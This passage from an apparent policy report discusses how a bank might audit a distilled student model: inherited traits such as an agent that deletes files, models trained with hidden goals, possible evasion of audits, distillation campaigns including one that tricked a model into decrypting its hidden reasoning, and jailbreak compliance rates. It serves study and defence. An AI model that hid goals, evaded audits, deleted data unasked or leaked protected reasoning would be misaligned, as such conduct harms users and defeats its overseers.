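The bank's small student is probably worse at recognising tests than a leading commercial model, and a realistic copy of the bank's systems would give it few clues that it was being tested. The bank should be more cautious about a clean test report on the teacher, because the teacher may well be such a commercial model. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing research model reliably and strategically evades audits, so researchers can't yet measure how often the methods above would catch a model that did.

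### What the teacher's name adds

Dang and colleagues argue that a model's history of distillation belongs in the safety assessment of any deployed agent. An auditor can use that history to shorten the list of traits to test. Suppose the bank can run 3,000 test tasks. If it divides them among 200 conceivable traits, each trait gets 15 tasks. The mildest of the deleting teacher's three students chose deletion first in 8.8% of trials, so it would have about a one in four chance of completing 15 tasks without deleting anything. If the teacher's test results point to five likely traits, each gets 600 tasks, and the same student would delete something in about 53 of them. The shorter list also reduces false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per trait, a clean student would fail about ten of the 200 tests on average, but would probably pass all five tests on the shorter list.

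If no such results exist, the auditor can search for unknown traits in the teacher, where they may be stronger than in the student. The findings will also help with every other student of that teacher. A trait that the teacher does not disclose may still show up in a new student. Prasanna and colleagues used 14 of the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents as teachers, and trained fresh copies of the original Llama model to match the teachers' probabilities on everyday questions. When a prompt pressed them to disclose a hidden goal, the new students did so in 65% of answers on average at the stage of training when they disclosed most often, compared with 22% for their teachers. An AI auditor that saw three answers and had no list of candidate traits identified at least the topic in 78% of attempts with the students and 38% with the teachers.

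Prasanna and colleagues suspect that a student learns the behaviour faster than it learns to hide it. The method was much weaker with a smaller student built on a different base model, which confessed in only 18% of answers. The method may fail if the teacher cannot describe its own behaviour, which is common in models trained on demonstrations. Confessions need checking because a clean model pressed to name a hidden goal sometimes invents one.

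A trait can change when it passes from teacher to student, so the auditor should also test for related traits. If the teacher tends to delete things, for example, the auditor should also check whether the student overwrites files or revokes access.

An auditor who knows the teacher can also build a better comparison model than the base by training another student from the same base, on the same prompts and with the same settings, but with answers from a different teacher. Comparing a student with its base can hide the teacher's influence, as it did for Tang and Yen's Granite students.

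The bank's student is small, so training 30 comparison students would probably take about a day on one data-centre processor. The bank could use them to repeat Madl's scan and to measure how much the deletion rate varies by chance between training runs. The supplier would have to provide the prompts and settings, and name the teacher. Without the teacher's name, the bank might unknowingly use the same teacher for its comparison students, and they could share the fault it was looking for.

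## Will those who know a model's teachers disclose them?

The bank needs the teacher's name to train those comparison students, and the supplier nearly always knows it. But the supplier may withhold the name for reasons that have little to do with whether the teacher was safe.

### What a name costs

Some suppliers lose nothing by naming a teacher. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that expressly permits distillation, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama". But Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a supplier that names Claude or GPT might be admitting a breach of contract. It could lose its access or face a lawsuit, and competitors would learn part of its method. Disclosure might also increase the supplier's liability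 to the bank, because if the named teacher had a documented tendency to delete things, the supplier would find it hard to claim that it could not have known of the risk.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that buyers can get sellers to reveal hidden information by assuming the worst about those who stay silent. Sellers of the best goods then disclose first, followed by the next best, until only the worst have a reason to say nothing. But this works only if disclosure is cheap and buyers can check it. Suppose that 20 of 100 suppliers used a teacher without permission, and only those 20 stay silent. If a tenth of the teachers in each group have a dangerous habit, the bank could infer something about a silent supplier's contracts but nothing about its student's safety.

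The teacher's owner has the opposite interest. It may lose customers to a cheap student, so it wants to find unauthorised students whether or not they are dangerous. It has less reason to publish its own model's faults, which the bank needs to know as much as the teacher's name.

### Campaigns seen from the teacher's side

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of harvesting Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. For these attributions, it relied on internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the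 campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, which would let Claude supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on those rewards would not pick up a text watermark.

According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests for harvesting Claude's answers with ordinary customers' requests. Resale makes even an honest account of a model's teachers less certain, because the buyer has to trust the reseller about which model wrote the answers.

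Later accusations involved larger numbers. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, with 151 million attributed to Alibaba.

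OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, reports an attempt to obtain protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it worked through a task, which OpenAI doesn't sell. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a single account would hardly have stood out. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence for this.

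OpenAI has since made such extraction harder. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Rawat and colleagues found that hidden reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to identify a student's teacher.

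### What the accusers showed about the students

Request logs show that somebody collected a teacher's answers, but not which answers a company kept, which model it trained on them or how much that model learned. Anthropic came closest to linking collected answers to a trained model in the case of MiniMax, whose public product plans fitted the timing of the campaign.

US agencies have named specific teachers and students. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running these campaigns, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The pairings it lists include Claude Fable 5 as a teacher of Moonshot's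 Kimi K3 and GPT-4o as a teacher of Kimi K2. The agencies give no test results from the student models to support these pairings.

The list for DeepSeek is also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean the updates DeepSeek released during 2025, but both teachers still came out after the stated period. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so using it did not necessarily breach any terms.

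Dates were also at issue in July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling US models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who sarcastically pointed out that Fable 5 went public only 15 days before Kimi K3 launched. The short gap makes it unlikely that K3 got most of its ability from Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in a final round of fine-tuning.

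Anthropic may be able to provide better evidence, because it holds Claude's full reasoning and Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic could measure whether K3 predicts Claude's reasoning better than an earlier Kimi model does, compare the result with those for other candidate teachers, and publish enough for others to repeat the test. This would give outsiders a measurement to dispute, but it would not settle the matter, because the margin between the two Kimi models varies so much from teacher to teacher.

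### Replies and motives

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese government has since responded to the US agencies. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson urged the US to stop making unfounded accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the Commerce Ministry, which called distillation a neutral technique that US developers also use and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models. If that is true, a general duty to disclose teacher models would also expose some US developers.

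Critics have questioned the accusers' motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, writes that the February report met with scepticism and recalls that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over its own training data. Anthropic had not announced lawsuits against the three companies. Several AI experts quoted by Shen called the claims about Kimi K3 political and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Fudan University (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that US companies and officials have turned into a policy dispute.

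The accusers have interests at stake. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and the US think tank CNAS (2026) warns that distillation helps Chinese developers just as AI begins to speed up AI research. These interests don't make the logs false, and several companies reported similar activity. But the interests are a good reason to want evidence that someone without a stake can check.

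### Do students lose their teacher's safeguards?

The accusers also make a safety claim that matters to any recipient. Anthropic writes that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. In an April memorandum quoted in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios went further, claiming that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

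The weaker claim is plausible. Some of a commercial model's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and stay with the owner. Refusals will also be rare in data collected to teach coding or tool use. But a student built on its own base model never had the teacher's safeguards, so its developer has failed to add protection but has not necessarily removed any.

Anthropic's February report contains no test of a student's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, presents distillation as a safety issue. In its experiment, which O’Shei summarises, students trained on exact reasoning for coding and defensive security tasks outperformed students trained on summaries. This is evidence that reasoning transfers skill, including skill an attacker could use, but not that the students became more willing to misuse it.

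Outside tests found weak safeguards in at least one of the accused companies' models. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek R1 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals), compared with 8% for the US models it tested. In January 2025, the technology company Cisco got R1 to comply with all 50 of the harmful prompts it tried. However, a model can have weak safeguards even if nobody has accused its developer of illicit distillation. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B complied with 96% of the prompts, and OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%.

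These tests predate most of the campaigns reported in 2026, and they can't separate the effect of distillation from the developer's other choices. Controlled experiments suggest that distillation could either weaken or strengthen a student's refusals. Seth and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually lowered refusal rates, whereas Tang and Yen's Granite student complied with fewer harmful requests after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model on the accused teacher's answers and another on comparable answers from elsewhere, then test both. A recipient should test the student's safeguards directly, whether or not the supplier had permission to use the teacher.

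One defence that the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend could create a safety problem. They advise US companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A student might learn the planted errors, and a recipient would not find them in the teacher's published test results, which describe the unaltered model. A company might also mistake an innocent customer for a distiller.

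### What the law requires

The European Union has the most specific disclosure rule. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers must state whether they trained on AI-generated data that they made or commissioned, including through distillation, and must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

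Two gaps remain. A developer could argue that the teacher generates no data in on-policy distillation. A developer may also have bought or collected text without knowing that a model wrote it.

The Act separately requires technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data, but the Act does not expressly require the origin to include a teacher's name.

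California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post a summary of their training data. They must say whether they used synthetic data and describe the datasets' sources or owners. A court might read "sources or owners" as including the teacher, but the law does not separately require developers to name one.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources. Regulators can ask a provider to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, so a regulator might learn a teacher's name without it becoming public. China's 2025 labelling rules apply to content that services generate or publish, not to a supplier's training records.

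US federal action in 2026 has focused on preventing distillation. Neither the April memorandum nor the September advisory requires a student model's supplier to disclose anything. Both houses of Congress were advancing bills on distillation in May, according to Fudan University.

| Rule | Must the developer declare AI-generated training text? | Must it name the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes, if it made or commissioned the text | Yes, for general-purpose models on the market |
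| EU technical documentation | As part of the data's type and origin | Not expressly |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes | Not expressly |
| China's 2023 measures | If a regulator asks about data sources | Possibly, if a regulator asks |
| US memorandum and advisory of 2026 | No | No |

The bank's student would probably escape even the EU rule. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needed about $7\times10^{23}$ operations, a third of which is $2.4\times10^{23}$. Three passes through 363 records of 1,000 tokens each take about $5\times10^{16}$, nearly five million times less than the threshold, yet a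 small student can inherit a dangerous habit from a tiny fraction of the threshold computation.

### Getting the teacher's name by other means

The bank's contract could require the supplier to list every model that wrote, rewrote or scored training data, confirm that it had permission, and report any change before delivering a new version. A supplier that refused would lose the sale. If it answered falsely, the bank could claim damages, but the supplier may judge that nobody will find out. If hiding a teacher is worth \$200,000 and discovery would cost \$1 million, a supplier that cares only about money will hide it whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. A \$5 million penalty would lower that threshold to 4%, but a small supplier could not pay that much.

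A supplier might be more willing to name the teacher to an independent auditor. The auditor could run the bank's deletion tasks on that teacher and report the results without the name. To fix the answer, the supplier would give the bank a digest

$$c = H(\text{name and version}\,\Vert\,r),$$

where $H$ and $\Vert$ have the same meaning as before and $r$ is a long random number known only to the supplier and the auditor. Without $r$, the bank could compute digests for a few hundred likely teachers and see which one matched. If somebody later discovered a fault in the teacher, the auditor could warn the bank, and the supplier could not claim to have named a different model.

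This arrangement suits suppliers that had permission to use the teacher but want to keep their methods secret. It gives less protection to a supplier in breach of contract, because a court might order the auditor to name the teacher, and a reputable auditor may refuse to help conceal a breach. The auditor must also check what the supplier says, for example by comparing the student's predictions with the named teacher's writing.

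Suppliers that lacked permission need some assurance from the teacher's owner. The owner could agree not to sue or ban a supplier over a safety disclosure, perhaps if the supplier stopped using the answers. US aviation has a comparable system, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. That system doesn't cover deliberate violations, and teachers' owners are unlikely to forgive organised harvesting by a competitor. Owners might accept such terms for a small company that bought a dataset without knowing who wrote it.

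Employees can also disclose a model's teachers. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, which would include a false training summary. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of the largest models' developers when they report catastrophic risks. It would probably not protect someone at the bank's supplier who reported an undeclared teacher, because the company is too small and lost accounts don't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

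A wider legal duty to disclose would cover suppliers whose customers lack the bank's bargaining power. It would also stop honest suppliers from losing business to competitors that say nothing. But a government can't easily enforce it against a foreign developer that publishes weights anonymously, and a supplier willing to break a contract may also be willing to file a false declaration.

A duty to disclose teachers would burden some developers far more than others. The bank's supplier used one teacher for 400 records and could write down its name, version and system prompt in minutes. A volunteer who merges several community models may be unable to find out which models taught them, because public datasets often contain answers from unnamed chatbots. The EU exempts most open models from the technical documentation but not from the public summary. If lawmakers punished every gap, small developers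 might stop publishing their datasets and histories, and recipients would know less than they do now. A fairer rule would require developers to state what they know, allow "unknown" as an answer, and penalise only deliberate falsehoods. Whoever deploys a student with an unknown teacher would then have to pay for testing it. In this case that is the bank, which has the money to do so and whose accounts are at risk.
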